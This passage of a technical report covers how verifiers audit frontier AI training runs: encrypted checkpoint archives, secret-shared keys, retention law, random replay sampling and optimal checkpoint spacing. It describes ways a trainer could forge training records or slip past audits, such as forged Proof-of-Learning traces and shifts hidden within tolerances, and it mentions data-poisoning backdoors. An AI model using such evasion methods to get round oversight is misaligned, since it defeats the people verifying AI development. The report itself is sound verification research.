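Encryption takes little compute. If one processor core encrypts 1 GB per second, encrypting one copy of all the checkpoints, saved every 100 steps, takes about 33,000 core-hours, compared with 84 million chip-hours for the run (arithmetic). The trainer should compress the checkpoints before encrypting them, because encrypted data look random and don't compress.

Each checkpoint should have its own key, so that opening one for a verifier does not open the others. At 32 bytes each, 5,000 keys take up only 160 kB (arithmetic). They are easy to guard but also easy to steal, so no single party should hold them all. To split a key K between two parties, the trainer picks a random number K₁ of the same length and calculates

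K₂ = K ⊕ K₁

where ⊕ compares the numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining K₁ and K₂ in the same way gives K again, while either half alone reveals nothing about it. If one party loses its half, however, nobody can open the checkpoint.

*Secret sharing* allows for such losses. To let any two of three parties recover a key, the trainer treats the key as a height on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a line through it with a random slope, and gives each party a different point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, whereas a single point fits every possible key. The actual calculation uses whole numbers modulo a large prime. With a curve instead of a line, the trainer can set other thresholds, such as three of five parties.

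Splitting the key stops the verifier from opening checkpoints alone and means a thief has to break into two organisations instead of one. It does not limit the trainer, who had the unencrypted checkpoints first and could have kept copies. The machine that combines the parts of the key can read the checkpoint, so the parts should be combined only inside a facility that both sides trust.

Encryption also lets the trainer cheat by archiving random bytes and calling them an encrypted checkpoint. The trainer can make this detectable by publishing a digest of the key and a Merkle root of the encrypted file alongside the digest of the training state. Anyone holding the file can then check it against the root without the key, and the trainer can't later blame a mismatch on a wrong key. The two sides still have to decrypt a random sample of the files and compare it with the published state digests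 to confirm that the files contain the declared checkpoints.

### Write-once storage, tape and several sites

*Write-once* storage stops anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. The published digests already expose changes, so its main benefit is preventing deletion by an intruder, an angry employee or the trainer's own management. To protect against management, someone other than the trainer has to administer the system. Even then, a person with access to the disks can destroy them.

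Someone who breaks in over a network can't reach tapes on a shelf. A common LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 TB, so by our calculation, checkpoints saved every 100 steps would fill about 6,700 cartridges. A single cartridge can hold all of the model's 16-bit weights, so stealing one could be enough to steal the model. The trainer should therefore encrypt the tapes too.

Keeping copies at several sites protects against fire and equipment failure, but each additional site is another target for theft. Suppose each site independently has a 1% chance of theft per year and a 2% chance of losing its copy over five years. Over those five years, going from one site to three lowers the chance of losing every copy from 2% to 0.0008% but raises the chance of at least one theft from 5% to 14%. Encryption makes this trade-off much easier because a stolen copy is useless without the key. The trainer can keep encrypted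 copies at several sites and concentrate its security effort on the keys.

### Checking that the data still exist

Stored data slowly decay. A common specification for large disks allows one unreadable bit in 10¹⁵. At that rate, reading 120 PB once would produce about 1,000 errors (arithmetic). A single wrong bit changes a checkpoint's digest. If the Merkle tree has a leaf for every megabyte, the trainer can find the damaged block and replace it from another copy.

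The trainer can check its disks often, because reading a 30 TB disk at 250 MB per second takes 33 hours and all the disks can be read at once. Tapes take longer because they share a few drives. With 20 drives reading 400 MB per second each, one pass through the 120 PB would take almost six months.

A verifier can check that the trainer still has the data without reading all of it. The verifier asks for a few random blocks of the encrypted files, and the trainer returns each block with its Merkle proof. Neither side should control the choice of blocks. Cankaya and colleagues describe a coin-flip protocol that would work here. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and a device combines them with XOR. The result is random if at least one side chose its number at random.

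If a share f of the blocks is missing, a check of k blocks finds a gap with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

which does not depend on the size of the archive. In Cankaya and colleagues' example, which concerns false records, 3,200 samples detect a false share of 0.1% with 96% probability. Here, 3,200 blocks of 1 MB come to 3.2 GB, plus about 4 MB of proofs (arithmetic).

A dishonest trainer is more likely to delete one awkward checkpoint than a random 0.1% of the archive. One checkpoint in 5,000 is 0.02% of the archive, and 3,200 samples would miss its deletion about half the time (arithmetic). The verifier should therefore sample blocks from every checkpoint separately. The trainer can also store 25% more data in a redundant code, so that any 80% of a checkpoint's blocks are enough to rebuild it. To make a checkpoint unrecoverable, the trainer would then have to delete more than a fifth of its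 blocks, and a random sample of 14 blocks would detect that with over 95% probability. The samples for all 5,000 checkpoints total 70 GB, less than a millionth of the archive (arithmetic). Computer scientists call this combination of redundant storage and random sampling a *proof of retrievability*.

If the trainer has promised copies at three sites, it could keep only one and use it to answer checks on all three. Encrypting each copy with a different key and setting a short deadline for answers makes this harder.

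### Moving checkpoints

The table compares ways to move the reference run's records. All its figures are calculated, assuming that no other traffic shares the link and that a cloud company charges 5 cents per gigabyte for data leaving its storage.

| What moves | Volume | 400 Gbit/s link | 10 Gbit/s link | 30 TB disks to ship | Cloud exit fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shard digests from every step | 560 GB | 11 seconds | 7 minutes | 1 | $28 |
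| One checkpoint | 24 TB | 8 minutes | 5 hours | 1 | $1,200 |
| Daily checkpoints | 2.4 PB | 13 hours | 22 days | 80 | $120,000 |
| Checkpoints every 1,000 steps | 12 PB | 2.8 days | 111 days | 400 | $600,000 |
| Checkpoints every 100 steps | 120 PB | 28 days | 3 years | 4,000 | $6 million |
| Every training state | 12 EB | 7.6 years | 304 years | 400,000 | $600 million |

Shipping disks is faster than using the network only for the largest archives. Filling the disks takes 33 hours if the trainer can write to all of them at once, and reading them takes another 33. With two days in transit, the transfer takes just under five days, whatever the number of disks (arithmetic). A 400-gigabit link would take much longer than that to send 120 PB, but less time to send 12 PB. Shipping also puts thousands of copies of the model on a truck, so the trainer should encrypt the disks and send the keys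 separately.

Cloud exit fees vary with the contract. At about 4 cents per gigabyte, moving a file out of the cloud once costs as much as buying new disk space to hold it at August 2026 prices (arithmetic). A trainer with its own cluster can avoid the fee by writing the second copy directly to another site during the run. At 100-step spacing, this needs about 14 GB per second, a little over a quarter of the capacity of a 400-gigabit link (arithmetic).

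Most of the archive never has to move, because the published digests already commit the trainer to every checkpoint and the verifier needs only the ones it decides to check. To re-run 50 stretches of 1,000 steps each, it needs 50 starting checkpoints and the batches that follow them. These total 1.2 PB, or about 1% of the 120 PB archive, and take 7 hours to send over the fast link (arithmetic). If the re-run is exact, the verifier can check the end states by comparing digests.

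If the trusted facility is next to the archive, even these checkpoints stay on the trainer's site, and only the results leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how nuclear inspectors already work this way, reading monitoring devices on site under the facility owner's supervision. As with network taps, the verifier would need its own seals and inspections.

### What developers must keep by law

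Laws adopted by late 2026 require developers to keep documents about their models, but none of the retention duties below covers checkpoints or the order of the training data.

| Rule | What the developer keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Model documentation, including earlier versions | 10 years after the model's release |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years |
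| New York RAISE Act | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documentation that Article 53 of the act requires from providers of general-purpose models, except for some open models. Signatories fill in a standard form that includes the model's architecture, its size and a description of the training process, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists datasets,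 computing and energy use. The law firm Freshfields notes that signatories must protect these records from unintended alteration. A Merkle root would be a good way to do that, but a verifier couldn't re-run a training step from the records because they are only descriptions.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required annual independent audits, and developers had to keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature then replaced that text. The governor signed the new version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The transparency rules in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contain no audit requirement,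 but a developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

Illinois goes furthest on audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework, and may see all materials reasonably necessary for this. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or removing anything. A verifier would inspect checkpoints under much the same conditions. For a model deployed from 2028 to 2031, the developer would have to keep the audit report until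 2036, but it could delete every checkpoint the day after training ended.

A developer could close this gap voluntarily by promising in its published framework to keep daily checkpoints for five years. The New York and Illinois laws both require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so breaking that promise would probably violate the law, and the Illinois auditor would have a reason to ask for the files.

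The two laws also require frameworks to describe how developers protect unreleased weights from theft. That presumably includes archived checkpoints, since developers rarely release them. But a theft by itself counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might never have to report a stolen archive.

The size threshold creates another gap. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later training phases. The reference run is just above this, at 1.2 × 10²⁶. Pre-training a model of the same size with DeepSeek's share of active parameters would take only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the laws would probably not apply to it (arithmetic).

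### A precedent in financial markets

Financial firms already have to keep records that outsiders can use against them. Cankaya and colleagues point to the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records orders on US stock and options markets, and to MiFID II, the EU's rules for financial markets. Regulators want complete records with exact times because some traders try to hide what they do. In 2013, for example, the US commodities regulator ordered Panther Energy Trading and its head to pay $2.8 million for "spoofing", which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. A record of completed trades would not show the cancelled orders, and a training log that leaves out dropped rollouts and abandoned branches has the same weakness.

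Finance also has a precedent for write-once storage. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep many records for three to six years, and for decades it allowed electronic copies only in a form that nobody could rewrite. Since 2023, brokers have been able to use a system that logs every change instead.

The comparison is limited because a training run usually has only one party, so a regulator can't check different parties' reports against each other as it can for a trade. Someone who steals a checkpoint also gets the product itself, not just a record of what the firm did, as with trading records.

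### Trade secrets and lawsuits

A transcript contains almost everything developers prefer to keep from competitors. Belfield says companies may consider a run's dates, amount of computation and training data commercially sensitive, because they reveal costs, capabilities and release plans. He suggests sharing limited information with the public and the full details only with trusted bodies, such as the developer's own government.

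Even if a trainer publishes only digests, publishing one every hour during a run lets competitors see when the run starts and stops, and perhaps when it is in trouble. The trainer could avoid this by publishing every hour, even between runs, using digests of random numbers when it has nothing to record, or by sending the digests only to the verifier.

The risk of lawsuits gives trainers a reason to keep fewer records. Belfield mentions the allegation that more openness about datasets could expose copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. A complete record of the data in training order would be stronger evidence, since it would show exactly when the model trained on a given book. The trainer may therefore want to delete its data as soon as the law allows.

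Once a lawsuit is likely, though, US courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence, even if it would normally delete it. This *litigation hold* can be expensive for a trainer that overwrites its checkpoints. At the earlier estimate of one recovery checkpoint every 25 steps, the reference run produces 4.8 PB of checkpoints per day. Keeping them all would take about $200,000 of bare disks each day (arithmetic). A court would probably accept keeping much less, but the trainer should agree on a deletion schedule with the verifier before the run, so that routine deletions don't look like an attempt to destroy evidence.

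### Shorter retention

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping sensitive data for a short time, perhaps days, if checks find no discrepancies. Deleting checkpoints gradually would preserve more evidence. The trainer could keep one every 100 steps for a year and then delete all but one a day, which would cut the archive from 120 PB to 2.4 PB (arithmetic).

The trainer should not choose which items to keep. In one variant the report describes, the verifier picks a random sample from the digests without seeing the data, and the trainer stores only that sample. A rule based on the digests, such as keeping every item whose digest starts with a certain pattern, is weaker because the trainer could make small changes to an item until its digest gave the result the trainer wanted.

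### Deletion by destroying keys

Personal data that the trainer has to delete may also be on write-once disks or on tapes in three different vaults. If the trainer encrypted those data with a separate key, it can destroy the key and leave the unreadable copies in place. To delete single documents this way, the reference run would need 50 billion 32-byte keys, or 1.6 TB (arithmetic). As with salts, the trainer has to generate these keys independently, and it also has to keep them on erasable storage and track every backup.

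The Merkle tree and the checks for missing blocks still work after the trainer destroys a key, since both can use the encrypted file. An auditor can still confirm that the file is the one the trainer archived, but can no longer check what was in it, and so can't confirm that the trainer deleted the right data and nothing else. As a precaution, the verifier, or someone it trusts, could inspect the data inside the secure facility before the trainer destroys the key, and sign a dated record of the reason for the deletion.

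Splitting a key also affects deletion. If decryption needs both halves of a key, either party can make a checkpoint unreadable by destroying its own half, and so destroy evidence. If any three of five parties can recover the key, at least three have to destroy their parts to make the checkpoint unreadable. But nobody can prove that they have no other copy of a key, so deletion always depends partly on trust.

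Deleting a document does not remove its influence on the weights, because every later checkpoint comes from a model trained on it. If a court ordered the trainer to delete those checkpoints too, removing a document used on the first day of training would mean deleting nearly the whole archive. The trainer could comply in seconds by destroying 160 kB of keys, which would leave the verifier with only the digests.

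## Re-running samples: how checkpoint spacing sets the verifier's cost

Replaying one step of the reference run costs about $400, and replaying all 500,000 costs as much as the original run (arithmetic). The verifier therefore replays only a random sample of the run. The smallest piece it can replay without the trainer's help is the interval between two retained checkpoints. Replaying one interval costs $40,000 with checkpoints every 100 steps, $400,000 with checkpoints every 1,000 steps, and $2 million with daily checkpoints (arithmetic).

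### The audit step by step

An audit of a finished run goes like this:

1. The trainer publishes the last head of its hash chain and a Merkle root over the digests of all retained checkpoints. This freezes the transcript.
2. Both sides wait for a random value that nobody could have known before the freeze, and use it to draw k intervals.
3. For each interval, the trainer supplies the starting checkpoint (24 TB) and the batches (400 MB per step). The verifier checks them against the published roots.
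4. The verifier loads the complete training state and re-runs the steps up to the next checkpoint, using the committed code and settings.
5. It compares the outcome with that checkpoint, either by digest or by measuring how far apart the two sets of weights are.
6. A missing file counts as a failure, and a mismatch leads to an investigation.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a version for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. For the draw, it proposes hashing the end of the chain together with the first output that a public randomness service publishes after the trainer freezes the transcript. This works only if the trainer can't prepare several frozen transcripts and pick the one with the most convenient draw.

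The researchers tested a prototype, with locally generated randomness, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The run had 100 steps and a checkpoint every five. Before it started, they planned three falsehoods: a wrong loss, a wrong figure for the size of an update, and a skipped update. The random draw picked ten steps. The verifier accepted the first seven and stopped after rejecting the eighth, where the record gave an update of size zero and the replay gave about 0.085. Separate targeted checks caught the other two falsehoods. Training took 363 seconds and the audit about 145, so on this short run the audit took about 40% as long as the training.

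### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

Most of this procedure comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that a developer could support a claim to own a model by showing the training that produced it. The proof contains information about the model recorded during training, the data points used to reach each recorded state, signatures of those data points, and other information such as the training settings. Jia and colleagues wanted checking to take less computation than training, and the proof to be small, ideally of constant size.

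The size of a proof made of checkpoints is the size of one training state multiplied by the number of steps and divided by the spacing, so it can't be constant. For a model with 124 million parameters, 18 full checkpoints take up about 27 GB, but the reference run needs 12 PB at a spacing of 1,000 steps (calculated). To store less, the verifier must accept longer intervals between checkpoints, which take more compute to re-run.

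To save computation, the verifier in this scheme re-runs the segments where the weights changed most, assuming that honest training changes them in small steps. Other researchers soon produced forged proofs that passed. Some forgeries exploited the trainer's freedom to choose the initial weights or the data order, while others kept every recorded change small enough to avoid attention. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such methods may suit only low-value tasks.

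The scheme also only has to resist a forger who spends less on computing than honest training would cost, as Choi and colleagues point out. A regulator would face a harder problem, because a developer hiding part of a real run has already paid for that run and may be willing to pay for the forgery too.

### Tests that use little re-running

Choi and colleagues fixed the initial weights and data order with a seed computed from the data. To find invented checkpoints, they added a test that only requires running the model, without training it. It relies on the fact that a model briefly overfits to text it has just seen. They measure this memorisation of a text d by a model with weights W as

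M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

If the transcript is honest, M for a text d is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then falls. The verifier calculates M for a small sample of texts at several neighbouring checkpoints and looks for peaks at checkpoints that don't match the transcript.

The same measure gives an upper limit on how much declared data a trainer skipped. A tenth of the held-out texts fall below the 10th percentile of the held-out texts' rise in M during a segment. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so a tenth of them should fall below that line too. If 4% of the declared texts fall below it, the trainer can have skipped at most 0.04/0.10 = 40% of the segment.

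The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The results were:

| False transcript | Simulation | What revealed it | What missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Switch to another run after checkpoint 9 | A jump in the weights; no memory of earlier declared data | – |
| Invented checkpoints | Weights interpolated from checkpoint 5 to the end | No memorisation peaks | Held-out loss, which looked normal |
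| Undeclared data added | 50% more of the same kind, or 5% of computer code, in one segment | A larger weight change; re-running the segment | The memorisation test |
| Declared data skipped | 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The upper limit on skipped data | – |

Honest and false segments differed clearly across 4 random seeds for added data and 20 for skipped data. These small experiments show that the signals exist, but they did not measure how often a verifier with a fixed threshold would catch a forgery. In the Pythia models, memorisation was easier to see at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million, which is encouraging for large runs. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

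The new tests cost 1.3% of the original training when 1% of the data is sampled, or $2.6 million for the reference run (arithmetic). They can't replace re-running, because a verifier can't test for memorisation of data it doesn't know about. Liu and Sharma's own comparison also found that the statistical tests don't reliably detect added data. Their system re-ran 1% of updates and caught nearly all added, removed or substituted data at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. That result comes from a small model, with 100 million parameters, and Choi and colleagues' results also come from small models.

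Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia's *Probabilistic audits for verifiable training and outcome improvement in decentralized learning* (2026) is also about random re-running. Liu and Sharma describe the approach as expensive for both trainer and verifier, because it requires checkpointing as well as replay. Their own system was much faster than the simple version of random re-running they used as a baseline. They have an interest in that comparison, but both expenses are real, and placing checkpoints closer together increases the storage needed while reducing the computation needed for replay.

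### How many samples

The formula for missing blocks in an archive also applies to false intervals. If a share f of the intervals is false, each random draw misses them with probability 1 − f, so k draws catch at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The table gives this probability for several sample sizes (arithmetic).

| Samples | 0.1% of intervals false | 1% false | 3% false | 10% false |
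|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 46% | 88% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For 95% confidence of catching a false interval, the verifier needs about 3/f samples, where f is the fraction of intervals that are false. This estimate allows the same interval to be drawn twice, and avoiding repeats makes detection slightly more likely. In an example from Xia and colleagues, 10 draws from 200 steps have a 22.8% chance of catching at least one of 5 false steps without repeats, compared with 22.4% if repeats are allowed. The difference grows when the sample covers much of the run, and with 100 draws from 100 daily intervals and no repeats, the verifier checks every interval.

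In the reference run, 3% is 15,000 steps, or three days of training on 1.5 trillion tokens, and 1% is one day on 500 billion (arithmetic). A verifier with 100 samples would miss a day of undeclared training more than a third of the time if the trainer kept it within as few intervals as possible. Spreading it out would make it easier to catch. With a checkpoint every 173 steps, 5,000 false steps scattered at random would affect 82% of the intervals, and two samples would catch the trainer with 97% probability (arithmetic).

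Sampling is much weaker against a single altered step. The verifier catches it only by drawing its interval, so the probability is

ks/T

where s is the spacing and T the total number of steps. This is simply the share of steps the verifier re-runs. With 100 samples and a spacing of 173 steps, it is 3.5%, and an even chance would require repeating half the run for $100 million (arithmetic). Later intervals give no second chance, because Xia and colleagues note that a trainer can compute every later step correctly from an altered state. A few steps can be enough to do harm. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, cite research showing that a small number of data points can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

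### Aiming the samples

A verifier might do better by concentrating on suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how unusual their reported loss changes and update sizes are, then draw 80% of the samples from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest from the remaining steps. They tested this on 200-step runs with five altered steps each.

When the learning rate in the altered steps was four times too high, the top-ranked group contained three of the five altered steps in every run. The verifier then needed 19 samples for a 90% chance of drawing at least one altered step, compared with 74 for random draws. When the altered steps skipped updates instead, the top-ranked group contained one of them in one run and none in the other two. The verifier needed 33 samples in the first of these runs and 92 in the other two, where the ranking was worse than drawing at random.

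In audits of a smaller model, ranking cut the median time by 49% and 67% for the two learning-rate tests but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. These sample sizes also depended on knowing which steps were false, which a real verifier wouldn't know. The trainer reports the losses and update sizes, so it can make false steps look ordinary. An audit between rivals should therefore keep most of its samples random.

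### The best spacing

Let C be the cost of the run and a the cost of keeping one checkpoint for the whole retention period. The trainer keeps T/s checkpoints, and the verifier re-runs k intervals, each of which is a share s/T of the run. The total is

cost = aT/s + kCs/T

A wider spacing lowers the storage term and raises the replay term. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

−aT/s² + kC/T = 0, so s = T · √(a/(kC))

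At this spacing the two terms are equal, and the total is 2√(akC).

For the reference run, take a storage price of $100 per terabyte over the retention period, so that a = $2,400. With C = $200 million and k = 100:

s = 500,000 · √(2,400 / 20,000,000,000) ≈ 173 steps

The trainer then keeps about 2,900 checkpoints, which take up 69 PB. Storage and replay cost about $6.9 million each, and together they come to 6.9% of the cost of the run (arithmetic).

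The next table repeats the calculation for 20 samples and for other storage prices. Storage costs $41 per terabyte for one copy on bare disks in August 2026, $164 for two copies with servers under the earlier assumption, and $514 for a complete system with disks and flash.

| Storage price per TB | Samples | Best spacing, in steps | Checkpoints | Volume | Storage cost, equal to replay cost | Total as share of the run |
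|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $41 | 20 | 248 | 2,020 | 48 PB | $2.0 million | 2.0% |
| $41 | 100 | 111 | 4,510 | 108 PB | $4.4 million | 4.4% |
| $100 | 20 | 387 | 1,290 | 31 PB | $3.1 million | 3.1% |
| $100 | 100 | 173 | 2,890 | 69 PB | $6.9 million | 6.9% |
| $164 | 20 | 496 | 1,010 | 24 PB | $4.0 million | 4.0% |
| $164 | 100 | 222 | 2,250 | 54 PB | $8.9 million | 8.9% |
| $514 | 20 | 878 | 570 | 14 PB | $7.0 million | 7.0% |
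| $514 | 100 | 393 | 1,270 | 31 PB | $15.7 million | 15.7% |

At the optimal spacing, the total cost grows with the square root of the number of samples, so five times as many samples cost about 2.2 times as much. Doubling or halving that spacing raises the total by 25%, but larger departures are expensive. With 100 samples and storage at $100 per terabyte, a spacing of 1,000 steps costs $1.2 million for storage and $40 million for replay. Daily checkpoints cost $240,000 to store, but replaying 100 samples then means repeating the whole run, which costs $200 million (arithmetic).

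For a model as sparse as DeepSeek's, the run costs about $31 million and the checkpoints are just as large. The best checkpoint spacing widens to about 440 steps, and the total cost falls to $5.4 million, but this is now 18% of the cost of the run (arithmetic).

The formula minimises the combined cost of storage and replay, but different parties may pay for each. A trainer who pays only for storage will prefer wider spacing than a verifier who pays only for replay, so they should agree on the spacing and on how to share the costs before the run.

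This conflict remains if the verifier re-runs a fixed share of the run, as in *OVIG*, which sets the number of samples as a fraction of all intervals. Re-running 1% costs $2 million at any spacing, but closer checkpoints let the verifier spread that computing over more parts of the run. With daily checkpoints, the verifier can re-run only one interval, which gives a 3% chance of catching a trainer who falsified 3% of the intervals. With checkpoints every 100 steps, the verifier can re-run 50, which gives a 78% chance (arithmetic).

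Drawing the samples during training, as in *SciCheck*, nearly eliminates the storage cost. Storing 100 starting checkpoints costs $240,000 (arithmetic), but the verifier then has to decide during the run how many samples to draw.

The formula leaves out two costs. Loading a checkpoint adds little. In the 7-billion-parameter tests by Xia and colleagues, it took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds or more for each replayed step. Deterministic kernels can add a lot, because the trainer has to use them for the whole run even if the verifier re-runs only a little of it. At the 8.2% slowdown given earlier, they cost more than storage and replay together.

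### Exact matches and tolerances

If the replay should reproduce every bit, the verifier compares two digests, and any change to the training state shows. If rounding makes that impossible, the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. Choi and colleagues use a relative error:

error = ‖W′ − W‖ / ½(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

Here W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W the recorded result, W′ the replayed result, and ‖ ‖ the distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the disagreement by the average distance the weights moved. Repeated honest replays show how much error to expect, and the verifier sets the limit slightly above that. *SciCheck* also compares the disagreement with the distance moved, while *OVIG* compares gradients and uses a majority vote by a committee of verifiers.

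A trainer can deliberately shift the weights by any amount up to the limit without failing the check. If the limit is 1% of an interval's movement and the trainer shifts the weights by that much in the same direction in each of 2,890 intervals, the shifts add up to the movement of about 29 whole intervals (1% of 2,890). This is an upper bound, because later training may undo part of each shift. Xia and colleagues require exact matches because shifts can accumulate in this way. If a verifier has to use a tolerance, closer checkpoints allow a tighter limit because rounding errors have fewer steps in which to grow.

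A tolerance also lowers the detection probability. If a re-run catches a false interval only with probability c, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − cf)ᵏ. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), a successor scheme designed to make cheating unprofitable, describes a mechanism in which each dishonest stage the verifier checks has an even chance of passing. With c = ½, the formula gives 100 samples a 78% chance of catching 3% falsification, down from 95%, and the verifier needs 200 samples to get back to 95%.

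In very large runs, hardware faults can make honest intervals fail an exact match. At the error rates that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, an interval of 173 steps contains between 0.3 and 3 silent errors on average. If each one changed the training state, between 25% and 95% of honest intervals would not match (arithmetic). Published tests are too small to show this problem. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. Auditors of a frontier run therefore need a way to investigate a mismatch before treating it as evidence of cheating.

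### Finding the first differing step

Digests from every step make such an investigation much easier, because two sides who disagree can find the first step where their digests differ by repeatedly halving the range. This takes at most 8 rounds within an interval of 173 steps, and about 19 for two complete runs (arithmetic). A neutral judge then has to repeat only that step, for about $400.

Computer scientists call this *refereed delegation*. A client gives the same job to several providers, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, adapted it to training in two phases:

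1. The trainers send the referee digests of their checkpoints. The referee finds the first difference, and the trainers re-run that stretch with closer checkpoints until a single step remains.
2. The trainers list the operations in that step, such as matrix multiplications, with digests of every input and output. The referee finds the first operation with the same inputs but different outputs, and repeats only that one.

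In this design, the digest of a step is the Merkle root over its list of operations, so a trainer can't change its account of the step between the phases. Repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. For the reference run, the money saved matters less than the fact that the judge no longer needs a cluster that can hold the whole model.

Arun and colleagues send up to 100 digests at once instead of halving the range each time, because the digests are so small that this is faster than many rounds of messages. They also avoid hashing every step, since hashing a model with 8 billion parameters took about 15 seconds on a laptop-class processor. With N checkpoints per level, each trainer repeats 1/N + 1/N² + … of the run, which is under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100. In the reference run with daily checkpoints, each trainer would repeat 5,000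 steps and then 50, at a cost of about $2 million per trainer (arithmetic). With a digest from every step, the two sides can exchange the full 16 MB list and find the differing step without re-running anything.

The method guarantees the right answer only if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them lie, the referee accepts a false result. It also requires two complete runs, which nobody will pay for at $200 million each. For a frontier model, the method is realistic only within a replayed interval, with the verifier as the second trainer.

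Finding the step doesn't show whether a fault or a deliberate change caused the difference. The trainer can repeat the step too, and if its result now agrees with the verifier's, the cause may have been a fault. A fault also looks more likely if the difference is confined to what one chip computed than if it is spread over the whole model, but neither sign is proof.

### Who needs which hardware

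The trainer needs no extra chips for replay unless it agrees to repeat steps itself. The verifier needs enough chips to hold the model in memory and finish in a reasonable time. Holding the 24 TB training state alone takes 300 chips with 80 GB each. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, a verifier with 1,000 chips needs 10 minutes per step, 29 hours per interval of 173 steps, and about four months for 100 intervals. The trainer's full cluster would need three and a half days for the same 100 intervals (arithmetic).

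Using fewer chips also changes the order of additions, which changes the rounding. Donaghy and colleagues solved this for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their software gives every sequence a fixed place in the data order, regardless of the number of chips. To replay a step on one device, it processes each original chip's share in turn and adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did.

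They also wrote every mathematical operation so that it gives the same bits on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. Training took 29.5 days on 48 H100s, and they published a digest for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step, so a large group of volunteers could check the whole run together. We calculate that replaying one step would take a single H100 about 15 minutes, while replaying a step of the reference run would take it about a week, even if the training state fitted in its memory.

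This reproducibility makes training less efficient. Arun and colleagues measured an overhead of about 60% for an earlier version of the same library. The complete run used the chips about a fifth as efficiently as optimised standard software, not counting the time for hashing. By simple arithmetic, the same fivefold penalty would raise the price of the reference run to about $1 billion.

| Comparison | Verifier's chips | Extra training time |
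|---|---|---|
| Exact, with deterministic kernels | Same type and software as the trainer's | 1.6–8.2% (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues), 13–50% (Xia and colleagues, 7 billion parameters) |
| Exact, with logged rounding directions | Other types of Nvidia GPU | 20–40% (Srivastava and colleagues) |
| Exact, with reproducible operations | Nvidia or Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | about 400% (Donaghy and colleagues) |
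| Within a tolerance | Any chips that can run the training code | none |

For a frontier run, the practical choice is between using deterministic kernels and tolerating small numerical differences. Deterministic kernels give much stronger evidence, but the verifier has to keep working chips of the type the trainer used for as long as it may want to replay the run.

To reduce the verifier's work, Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer repeat a chosen interval on its own cluster and save checkpoints closer together. If the trainer published a digest of every step during training, the verifier could pick a single step at random. The trainer would replay from the preceding checkpoint up to that step and hand over the state, which would have to match the published digest. The verifier would then repeat only that step. For 100 samples, the verifier would spend about $40,000 and need 17 hours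 on 1,000 chips. The trainer would replay half an interval per sample on average, for about $3.5 million in total (arithmetic). Detection would depend on the share of steps falsified rather than the share of intervals, so a trainer who falsified 3% of the steps would still face a 95% chance of being caught.
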